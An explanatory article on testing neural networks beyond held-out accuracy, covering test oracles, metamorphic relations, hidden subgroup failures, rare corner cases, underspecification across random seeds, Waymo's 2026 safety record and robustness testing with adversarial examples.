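# Testing neural networks beyond held-out accuracy: robustness, fairness and interpretability oracles

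## What is a held-out set, and what is a test oracle?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts on examples, rather than from rules written by hand. In supervised learning, the most widely used kind of training, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer somebody has judged correct, such as a photograph with the word "cat", a scan with a diagnosis, or a frame from a car's camera with the human driver's steering angle. The standard way to estimate how well the network will do on inputs it was not trained on is to set aside some labelled examples before training, run the trained network on them and count the correct answers.

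### The held-out set and its score

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights, and the validation data to make choices that training leaves open, such as how many layers the network should have or when training should stop. They use the test data, or held-out set, only to measure the network's accuracy, not to build it.

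Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count any examples that helped to pick a model as development data, whatever the file is called. A developer who tries fifty versions of a network on the same test data and keeps the one with the highest score has partly selected for luck, which will not carry over to new inputs.

Accuracy itself is simple. If $h(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$, and the held-out set contains inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, then accuracy is

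$$\hat{E}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. So 950 right answers out of 1,000 make 95%. What the developer would like to know is a different quantity,

$$E(h)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)=c(x)\big],$$

the probability that the network gives the true answer $c(x)$ to an input drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of inputs it will meet in use. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, define correctness by this probability and treat the score on test data as an estimate of it.

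The estimate is good when the held-out examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$. With 1,000 such draws and a score of 95%, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between score and truth) is about 0.7 percentage points. But independence is easy to lose. Baygin and colleagues give the case of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for any claim about new people. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be 1.2 points if all 600 recordings were independent, but it can reach 5.5 points if each person's recordings tend to be all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly. If recordings from one person are in both the training and held-out sets, the score estimates performance on people whose data the network trained on, which is usually an easier task.

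A single split can also give a score that is too high or too low by chance. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore replaces one 80:20 split with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Averaging the five scores makes the estimate depend less on any one split, but it doesn't address where the examples came from, which is often the bigger problem.

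Held-out examples tend to come from the same collection as the training data, such as the same hospitals, cameras and few months. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates performance on similar inputs, and it carries over to deployment only if the inputs there are similar too. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that in the history of image recognition, model rankings tend to repeat from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. This suggests that held-out scores are more reliable for comparing two networks than for predicting the error rate of either in use. Because a held-out score is an average, it can also hide errors that cluster on a few kinds of input.

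### The oracle problem

Counting right answers requires a way to tell which answers are right. Software testers call this a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether a system's output on a test input is acceptable. In *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles*, Howden traces the term to a 1978 paper of his own.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle more exactly, as a partial function from tests (what the tester did to the system, and what came out) to true or false. "Partial" means that the function may have no value for some tests. They also define the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is right about every test and that nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle therefore lets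 faults through, while an incomplete one raises false alarms by flagging correct outputs as faults.

The oracle problem is that the correct output for a test input can be difficult or expensive to determine. Testers faced this problem well before neural networks were common. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not know the answer.

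Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by their approach to the test oracle problem. Of these, 317 used formal specifications, and 245 derived an oracle from other sources, such as documentation or an older version of the program. Another 76 relied on obvious symptoms such as crashes, and the remaining 56 dealt with testing without an automatic oracle, mostly by reducing human effort. Specifications and crashes are of little help in testing a neural network, because nobody can define in formal logic what makes an image a photograph of a cat, and a network that mislabels the image does not crash.

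### Why labels run out

That leaves people as the oracle, and a label is a person's judgment, recorded in advance. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls labelled data the most natural oracle for any software. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data are the oracle in machine learning, and that they may misrepresent the problem.

As an oracle, a set of labels is a partial function, defined only for the few inputs that somebody has labelled. A slightly brightened copy of a labelled photograph strictly has no label until somebody decides that the original label still applies. Almost all inputs to a deployed network are unlabelled. A hospital, for example, runs a network on new scans because it does not yet have diagnoses for them.

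More labels help, but they cost money. Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually buy them from specialist firms, and the work often needs people who know the field. Finding a fault that affects one input in 10,000 takes, on average, 10,000 labels. For large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, Terragni thinks real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs.

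Some outputs have no single correct label. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) that a question put to a language model may have many acceptable answers, so an answer that differs from the stored one is not necessarily wrong. Photographs can also be hard to label. Seca gives the example of a bucket of oranges, which one person would label "bucket" and another "oranges".

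Still, a tester can often be sure that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. No cosine exceeds 1, so the output must be wrong. Howden calls such a check a necessity oracle. It tests a condition that every correct output must meet, so its only verdicts are "invalid" and "unknown". Most substitutes for labels work this way. One of Howden's examples is a program that merges two sorted files. If the merged file is not as long as the two originals together, the output is wrong, but the right length does not prove that the contents are right.

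### Metamorphic relations

A condition on a single output is often too weak to catch many errors. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed conditions that link several runs of the same program. Testers ordinarily studied the tests that failed and put aside the ones that passed. Chen and his co-authors saw this as a waste, so they used each passed test to construct new ones.

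Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can easily check that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must also have length 34, so the tester can swap the start and finish and run the program again. If the route passes through some point in the middle, the shortest distances from the start to that point and from there to the finish must also add up to 34. Chen and colleagues include a faulty program that these extra runs expose.

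A rule like this, which states how outputs should be related when inputs are related in a given way, is called a metamorphic relation. The textbook example is the sine function, for which $\sin x=\sin(\pi-x)$ at every $x$. Suppose a program approximates the sine of $x$ as $x-x^3/6$, which is accurate only near zero, and the tester has no table of sines. The tester first runs the program on $x=1$, the original or seed input, and gets 0.833. The tester then changes the seed to make the follow-up input, $\pi-1$, or about 2.142, and gets 0.505. The two outputs should be equal apart from rounding, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing that the sine of 1 is 0.841. The check can still miss errors, since a program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies the relation.

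Terragni writes the general form as an implication, $R_i\Rightarrow R_o$: if the input relation holds, the output relation must hold. For the sine it reads

$$x_2=\pi-x_1\;\Rightarrow\;f(x_2)=f(x_1).$$

Zheng and colleagues give a version for any number of runs. For a function $f:X\to Y$, a metamorphic relation is a relation $R\subset X^n\times Y^n$, with $n\ge 2$, that the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the outputs $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$ must satisfy if the system is correct. Some of the inputs are seeds, and the tester constructs the others, called follow-ups, from them. This sometimes requires the seeds' outputs too, as with the midpoint of the route. The tester chooses seeds, constructs follow-ups, runs the system on all of them and checks the relation, and a test that breaks the relation is called a violation.

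With images, the relation usually rests on a change that should not matter. Zhang and colleagues describe work on networks that steer a car, where the researchers altered the weather in the picture. Let $x$ be a photograph of a road in sunshine and $x'$ the same scene with rain added. The road has not moved, so the steering angle should stay within some small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$x'=\mathrm{rain}(x)\;\Rightarrow\;|h(x')-h(x)|\le\varepsilon.$$

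This test doesn't require knowing the correct steering angle. If the network steers two degrees left in sunshine and twenty degrees right in rain on the same road, that counts as a violation because the two answers cannot both be right. However, the test passes if the network makes the same steering error in both kinds of weather.

A tester defines the relation once and can apply it to as many seeds as there are unlabelled photographs, which is Terragni's main argument for the method. But the relation may be less certain than the sine relation, which is a theorem. It is a judgement that rain doesn't change the correct steering angle, and it holds only if the artificial rain looks like rain and does not hide the road. Seca passes on a distinction between properties that an algorithm must have and properties that users merely expect. Breaking the first kind points to a fault in the program.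 Breaking the second kind, which includes most relations for trained networks, shows a gap between what the program does and what users want.

This leads to false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues rate as rare in traditional software testing and prevalent in machine learning testing. The rate varies considerably, though. One group in their survey looked for errors in unlabelled self-driving data by checking that similar images were classified consistently, and reached a precision of 0.94, meaning 94 in 100 alarms were real.

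Some metamorphic relations concern the training program rather than the trained network. For instance, many learning algorithms should produce a model that behaves the same after the training examples are shuffled. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which relations based on reordering and rescaling data found 71% of the bugs that researchers had planted in image-classification software. Such tests catch coding mistakes, but a driving network trained with correct code can still fail on a rainy road.

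### Several models, and measurements with a threshold

When the correct answer is unknown, a tester can also compare a program's output with that of a second program. Weyuker and Davis called an independently written version of a program a pseudo-oracle. If the two versions give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one version is at fault. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that applied this method to two standard classification algorithms. It found 16 faults across 7 implementations of naive Bayes and 13 across 19 implementations of k-nearest neighbours. DeepXplore, a testing tool for neural networks, applies the same idea by searching for inputs on which several trained networks disagree. Agreement is only weak evidence that the networks are correct, since they may share a mistake.

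Other testers measure a property of the network. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define robustness as the accuracy a system loses when somebody perturbs its data or another of its components: $r=E(S)-E(\delta(S))$, where $S$ is the system and $\delta(S)$ the perturbed one. A network that scores 95% on clear photographs and 88% on blurred ones loses seven points. The survey says that measurements of robustness, fairness and interpretability are not direct oracles, though testers can compare them with an expected value. The formula doesn't set that value, so somebody has to decide, for instance, that a loss of more than five points is a failure.

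The distinction is not always sharp, because some definitions contain their own threshold. Zhang and colleagues say that testers can use certain definitions of fairness directly to detect violations. For example, if a definition requires two groups to receive loans at equal rates, any difference violates it. But a finite sample will nearly always show some difference, so in practice the tester still has to choose a tolerance.

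### Two meanings of "domain-specific"

A domain-specific oracle is a pass-or-fail rule based on knowledge of a property or an application rather than on a label for each input. Rules based on a property are rather different from rules based on an application.

A rule for testing a property can be reused across applications. For robustness, a small change to the input should not change the answer. For fairness, changing only an applicant's sex should not change the decision. Interpretability is harder to define, but one possible rule is that if an explanation identifies part of the input as decisive, removing that part should change the output. All three rules are metamorphic relations, and none depends on whether the network processes scans or loan applications.

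An application-specific rule relies on facts about one task. Zhang and colleagues describe two that Kang and co-workers wrote for networks that draw boxes around cars in video. One flags a box that flickers from frame to frame, since real cars do not vanish and reappear. The other flags a box around one car that contains other boxes. The flicker rule compares outputs across frames, much as a metamorphic relation does, while the nested-box rule needs only one output, like the check that no cosine exceeds 1.

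Many useful rules draw on both kinds of knowledge. The steering test is a robustness rule in form, but it takes knowledge of driving to know that rain should not change the steering angle. The same rule would be wrong for speed, because a careful driver slows down in the rain.

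## Which failures can a high held-out score hide?

Writing such rules is worth the effort only if they catch faults that a held-out score would miss. A network with a high score may still have serious faults for four main reasons. The score is an average, so a bad result for a small group barely changes it. A rare condition may not appear in the held-out set at all. The held-out examples usually have the same gaps and misleading patterns as the training data. And networks with equal scores can work in different ways, so they may give different answers once the inputs change.

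### Averages over unequal groups

Suppose a network classifies scans from 1,000 people, 800 from one group and 200 from another. It is right for 98% of the larger group (784 people) and 83% of the smaller one (166 people). That makes 950 right answers, or 95% overall. But the error rate is 17% in the smaller group and 2% in the larger, and the smaller group has 34 of the 50 errors with only a fifth of the people. In general, overall accuracy is

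$$A=\sum_g p_g A_g,$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the examples and $A_g$ is the accuracy within it. The smaller the share, the less the group counts. A network could even be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data and still score 95%.

Calculating accuracy for each group is easy when the group of each example is recorded, but often it isn't. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subgroups. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

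One network that detects hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.994, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture above a randomly chosen one without a fracture 99.4% of the time. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all the fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed only about seven cervical fractures and four subtle ones, but gaps this large would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.01).

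In another dataset, of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Inaccurate labels partly explain the low score, since only 60% of the images in which a radiologist saw degenerative disease were labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much to patients, because the disease is rarely urgent.

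The problem persists in medical imaging, where the groups on which a system fails do not always match the information developers have about each image, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

### Rare conditions

A corner case is a valid but rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, on which a model may fail. Suppose a driving network fails whenever an overturned lorry blocks the lane, and that this happens in one input out of 20,000. The probability that a random test set of 10,000 examples contains no such input is

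$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61.$$

So there is a 61% chance that no input in the test set triggers the fault. If the deployed network processes a million inputs a day, it will fail in this way on about 50 of them.

The tester needs about 60,000 random examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one overturned lorry. Even then, one error in 60,000 would lower the score by less than 0.002 percentage points, which probably nobody would notice.

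A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of passing $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any $p$ that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest failure rate left is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is six times the frequency of the overturned lorry. Showing that a network fails less than once in a million inputs would take three million tests without a failure, each with a correct label.

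The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. The 600 brain-wave recordings came from 30 people, so a perfect score might put the upper limit closer to 3/30 (10%) than to 3/600 (0.5%). None of this arithmetic depends on how good the network is, so it applies equally to the models of 2026 and older ones.

### Test data with the same faults as the training data

When developers split one dataset into training and held-out parts, anything the dataset lacks is missing from both. A misleading pattern will usually appear in both, so a network that uses it will get a good held-out score. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the collected data but is not what the task is about.

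Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a likely case in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One condition to detect was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on this collection and noticed that many of the X-rays in which it missed a pneumothorax showed no drain.

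The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain". About 80% had a drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on the cases that matter more to a hospital, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The gap suggests that the network relied on drains but doesn't quite prove it, since the treated cases may also have been larger and easier to see. Whatever the cause, the overall score overstated how well the network performed on untreated cases.

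*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a similar problem with a network for diagnosing skin lesions. The network relied strongly on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps predict the label, so a network that uses it should outscore one that ignores it on data from the same source. But in practice the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so no doctor will have drawn the ink yet.

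Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) point out in *Testing Deep Learning Models* that companies usually build industrial datasets by recording a system in operation, and past biases get into the data unnoticed. Conditions may also change gradually after deployment, so that even a representative test set goes out of date.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined how much a score can depend on the particular image collection when there is no obvious shortcut. They made new test sets for two standard collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions for choosing images that fit each class. They then ran a wide range of existing networks on the 10,000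 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing networks on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, built to follow the original collection process closely. Every network was less accurate on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

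Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are the image distributions they come from. The term $L_S-L_{\mathcal D}$ reflects years of tuning networks to the old test set, $L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'}$ reflects any difference between the two distributions, and $L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}$ reflects random variation in drawing the new test set.

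With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop in accuracy from the old test sets to the new ones. Newer networks gained more on the new images than on the old ones, with each extra point on the old test set matched by about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If tuning to the old test sets were the main cause of the drop, newer networks should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still explain an equal part of every network's drop, but they think differences in the images are the more likely explanation.

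To check this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, which differed in the share of workers who had picked each image as a good fit for its class.

| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
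| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points across them. That is as wide as the range among the networks tested, excluding AlexNet (an influential early network) and others at its level. The match to the old test set may not have been exact, because a share based on about ten workers only roughly measures how hard an image is. Still, a small choice in collecting the data changed the score a lot. People, by contrast, did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones.

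These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the 11-point drop is not an estimate for current models. But sensitivity to small changes in the data remains a concern. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle differences in how a machine takes an image can reduce accuracy without triggering the usual detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

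### Equal scores from different networks

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same held-out score, much as an equation such as $x+y=10$ has many solutions. If those networks behave differently once deployed, a developer cannot use the score to choose among them.

This differs from the surgical ink problem, where the shortcut gives a higher held-out score than the intended method. Here a network that uses the intended method may score as well as the others, and whether the developer gets that network depends partly on luck.

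D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. This seed is unrelated to the seed inputs of metamorphic testing. The 50 networks had almost identical held-out accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Held-out accuracy barely predicted which networks would do better on the pixelated images.

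Two networks from the group also gave different answers, on average, for 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. They disagreed on 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

A larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate but still had the problem. Across 30 versions of this network, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on the held-out set and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

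The medical results are less dramatic. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). They also made ten versions of a network for skin conditions and compared accuracy across skin types. For most types, the variation was no larger than random noise would produce, but for type IV on a six-point scale it seemed to be larger (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because they compared several skin types.

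More recent work finds that the random seed still matters. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, reports twelve runs of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further for a particular task. Of the 1,000 test items, 92.0% were right in every run and 1.8% were wrong in every run. The other 6.2% changed from run to run, which the paper attributes to the seed alone. With one seed, more training data seemed to help, as the error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035, but the average over three new seeds stayed flat as the data grew.

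If two copies of one model trained with different seeds can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may not mean that one design is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging comparisons to estimate how much more evidence a researcher needs to account for the seed.

Language models add a separate source of variation because they usually choose their words partly at random. A model can therefore get different scores on the same questions without any change to its weights. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that on some benchmarks a small reasoning model with a lucky random seed could match or beat a larger one. This variation is measurement noise rather than underspecification, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

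### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis are a real-world example of a good average alongside a serious failure. Their record differs from a held-out test because there is no label for each decision, and because it measures a whole service, including remote staff who sometimes help the cars, rather than a single network.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, based on about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024.

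Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure six days earlier. In a separate incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's regulator called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

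Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could drive into a closed construction zone and keep going, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Freeway rides began to return in late July, and the cars entered construction zones again. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

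The 82% figure could not have revealed this failure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and counts only crashes. The cars have driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison, and Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Even on surface streets, the average hides wide variation by city and crash type. IIHS found that the crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. By Waymo's own count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes were down only 48%.

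Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the rule of three applies here too. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, it gives an upper limit of about 0.045 per million miles. That is well below the human rate of 0.15, which is good evidence that the cars are safer by this measure. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the upper limit is about 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of such crashes could easily be luck. Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths, because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

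Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. A record built up over several years may therefore not describe the cars now on the road.

### What better labelled data can fix

Better test sets, with more varied examples and a separate score for each group, would reveal many of these failures.

Scoring each group separately can reveal failures that an average hides, when the data record the relevant groups and each group is large enough. With 38 subtle fractures and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to two points would take nearly 900 subtle fractures. Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 would have fewer than ten examples per group on average. The scores also do not show which differences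 between groups are unfair.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find subgroups that nobody had recorded. An expert can label the test data in more detail, but may not think of every important subgroup. A person can look through the errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains, but rare patterns are easy to miss. A program can also cluster images that the network represents similarly and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked for the drains, which were in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. It failed on the bone X-rays, where the two clusters were nearly alike. The 2026 chest X-ray paper suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore details that should not affect the answer, so its internal representation may leave out the property that the failures share.

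Testers can deliberately collect examples of a rare condition, but only if somebody has thought of that condition. If a network handles 300 independent examples of construction closures without a failure, its failure rate in closures is probably below 1%. Finding 300 examples by random sampling would take about six million inputs for a condition that occurs once in 20,000.

When the training and held-out data come from the same source, finding the failures this hides requires labelled data from a different source. Another 10,000 X-rays from the same hospital would make the accuracy estimate more precise but no more relevant to a second hospital. Labelled X-rays from the second hospital would help, but only for that hospital and others like it.

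Labelled data from the place of use can also reveal differences between networks with equal held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the specific behaviour that an application needs, and labelled images from the new camera could show which of the ten retina networks performs best with it. The result applies only to that trained network, so a developer who retrains it with a different seed has to repeat the test.

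All of these repairs require labels. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Their method saves effort by having people label the inputs on which the network is least certain first, but a network that has learned to look for chest drains may be quite certain when it is wrong.

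## How can a test find robustness failures without new labels?

The robustness oracle needs no new labels because it only checks that a small change to the input leaves the network's answer the same. The tester has to decide what counts as a small change.

### The rule and its distance

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, define this oracle in terms of distance. They start from a set $O$ of inputs, such as the training data, whose classification they assume to be correct. A test input $x'$ is valid if some member of $O$ lies close to it:

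$$\exists x\in O:\ \|x-x'\|\le b.$$

The closest member of $O$ acts as the seed $x$, and $b$ is the largest change the tester allows. The test passes if

$$h(x')=h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is again the network's answer to $x$. If the network classifies the seed correctly, the follow-up must therefore get the seed's label. A follow-up that fails the test is an adversarial example. The name comes from research on attackers who alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer.

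Much depends on how the tester measures distance. Three common measures treat a greyscale image as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, two quite different changes can have the same $L_2$ distance:

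| Change to an image of 784 pixels | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels turn from black to white | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |

The brightening doesn't change the digit's shape, but eight white pixels can add a short stroke to it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues give a more striking example. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise with the same $L_2$ size as that change to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible.

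The bound $b$ is also a choice. Sun and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 by $L_\infty$, or up to 100 pixels by $L_0$. On MNIST, the first bound lets every pixel change by nearly a third of the range from black to white, and the second lets an eighth of the pixels change completely. In one set of tests, 13.9% of the inputs they generated for an MNIST network were adversarial examples by $L_\infty$, but only 0.5% were by $L_0$. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rates were 0.8% by $L_\infty$ and 5.6% by $L_0$. The MNIST network therefore looks less robust than the CIFAR-10 network by $L_\infty$ but more robust by $L_0$, so a failure rate means little unless the distance and bound are reported with it.

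Pixel distances are a poor guide to fog, blur and rotation. Turning a photograph by ten degrees changes most of its pixels, many of them a lot, but a person recognises the object as easily as before. For such changes, the tester replaces the distance with a named transformation and a range of strengths:

$$h(T_\theta(x))=h(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

If $T$ adds fog, $\theta$ is the fog's density and $\Theta$ is the range of densities at which a person could still tell what the picture shows. If $T$ is a rotation, $\theta$ is the angle. Text has no obvious equivalent of density or angle, so the tester rephrases a question and relies on a judgement that the two versions mean the same thing. The answers only have to agree in meaning, since even a perfectly consistent language model may word them differently.

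### Changed answers and wrong answers

Comparing a network's new answer with its earlier one shows whether the answer changed, not whether it is right. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, and the tester adds fog to all 1,000. Of the 950 it got right without fog, 120 get a different answer with fog. Of the 50 it got wrong, 40 get the same wrong answer and 10 get a new one.

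| What happens to the image | Number | Compared with the earlier answer | Compared with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in clear air, right in fog | 830 | Pass | Pass |
| Right in clear air, wrong in fog | 120 | Violation | Error |
| Same wrong answer both times | 40 | Pass | Error |
| Wrong in clear air, new answer in fog | 10 | Violation | Error, unless the new answer is right |

Comparing each new answer with the earlier one gives 130 violations. Comparing it with the label gives 160 to 170 errors, depending on how many of the last ten images the network now gets right by luck. If the tester keeps only the correctly classified seeds, as Sun and colleagues assume, there are 120 violations in 950 tests (12.6%).

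Here the tester could copy each label from the clear image to the foggy one, which requires no new labelling and catches the 40 repeated mistakes. But with unlabelled images from a deployed camera, the tester can only compare the model's answer with its earlier one, so repeated mistakes like these go unnoticed.

The violations still put a lower limit on the number of errors. If fog doesn't change what an image shows, two different answers cannot both be right, so every violation includes at least one error. Writing $v$ for the share of images with a violation and $e$ for the error rates,

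$$v\le e_{\text{clear}}+e_{\text{fog}}.$$

A tester who sees a 13% violation rate can conclude, without labels, that the average of the two error rates is at least 6.5%. In this example the true average is between 10.5% and 11%.

### Searching for failing inputs

A tester who adds fog at one density tries only one follow-up per seed, but the rule covers every change within the bound. There are far too many of these to try, so the tester has to search for changes that make the network fail.

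Random changes are the easiest to make but rarely find the worst cases. For one MNIST digit, Sun and colleagues drew a million random pairs of nearby images and measured how much the network's internal values changed relative to the change in the image. The largest ratio was 3.23, while their guided search found pairs with ratios up to 10.38.

Gradient-guided search uses the network's own weights to choose the change. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the right label a low score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:

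$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(h(x),y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the label. If a seed input has no label, the tester can use the network's own prediction as $y$ and search for a change to the input that alters that prediction.

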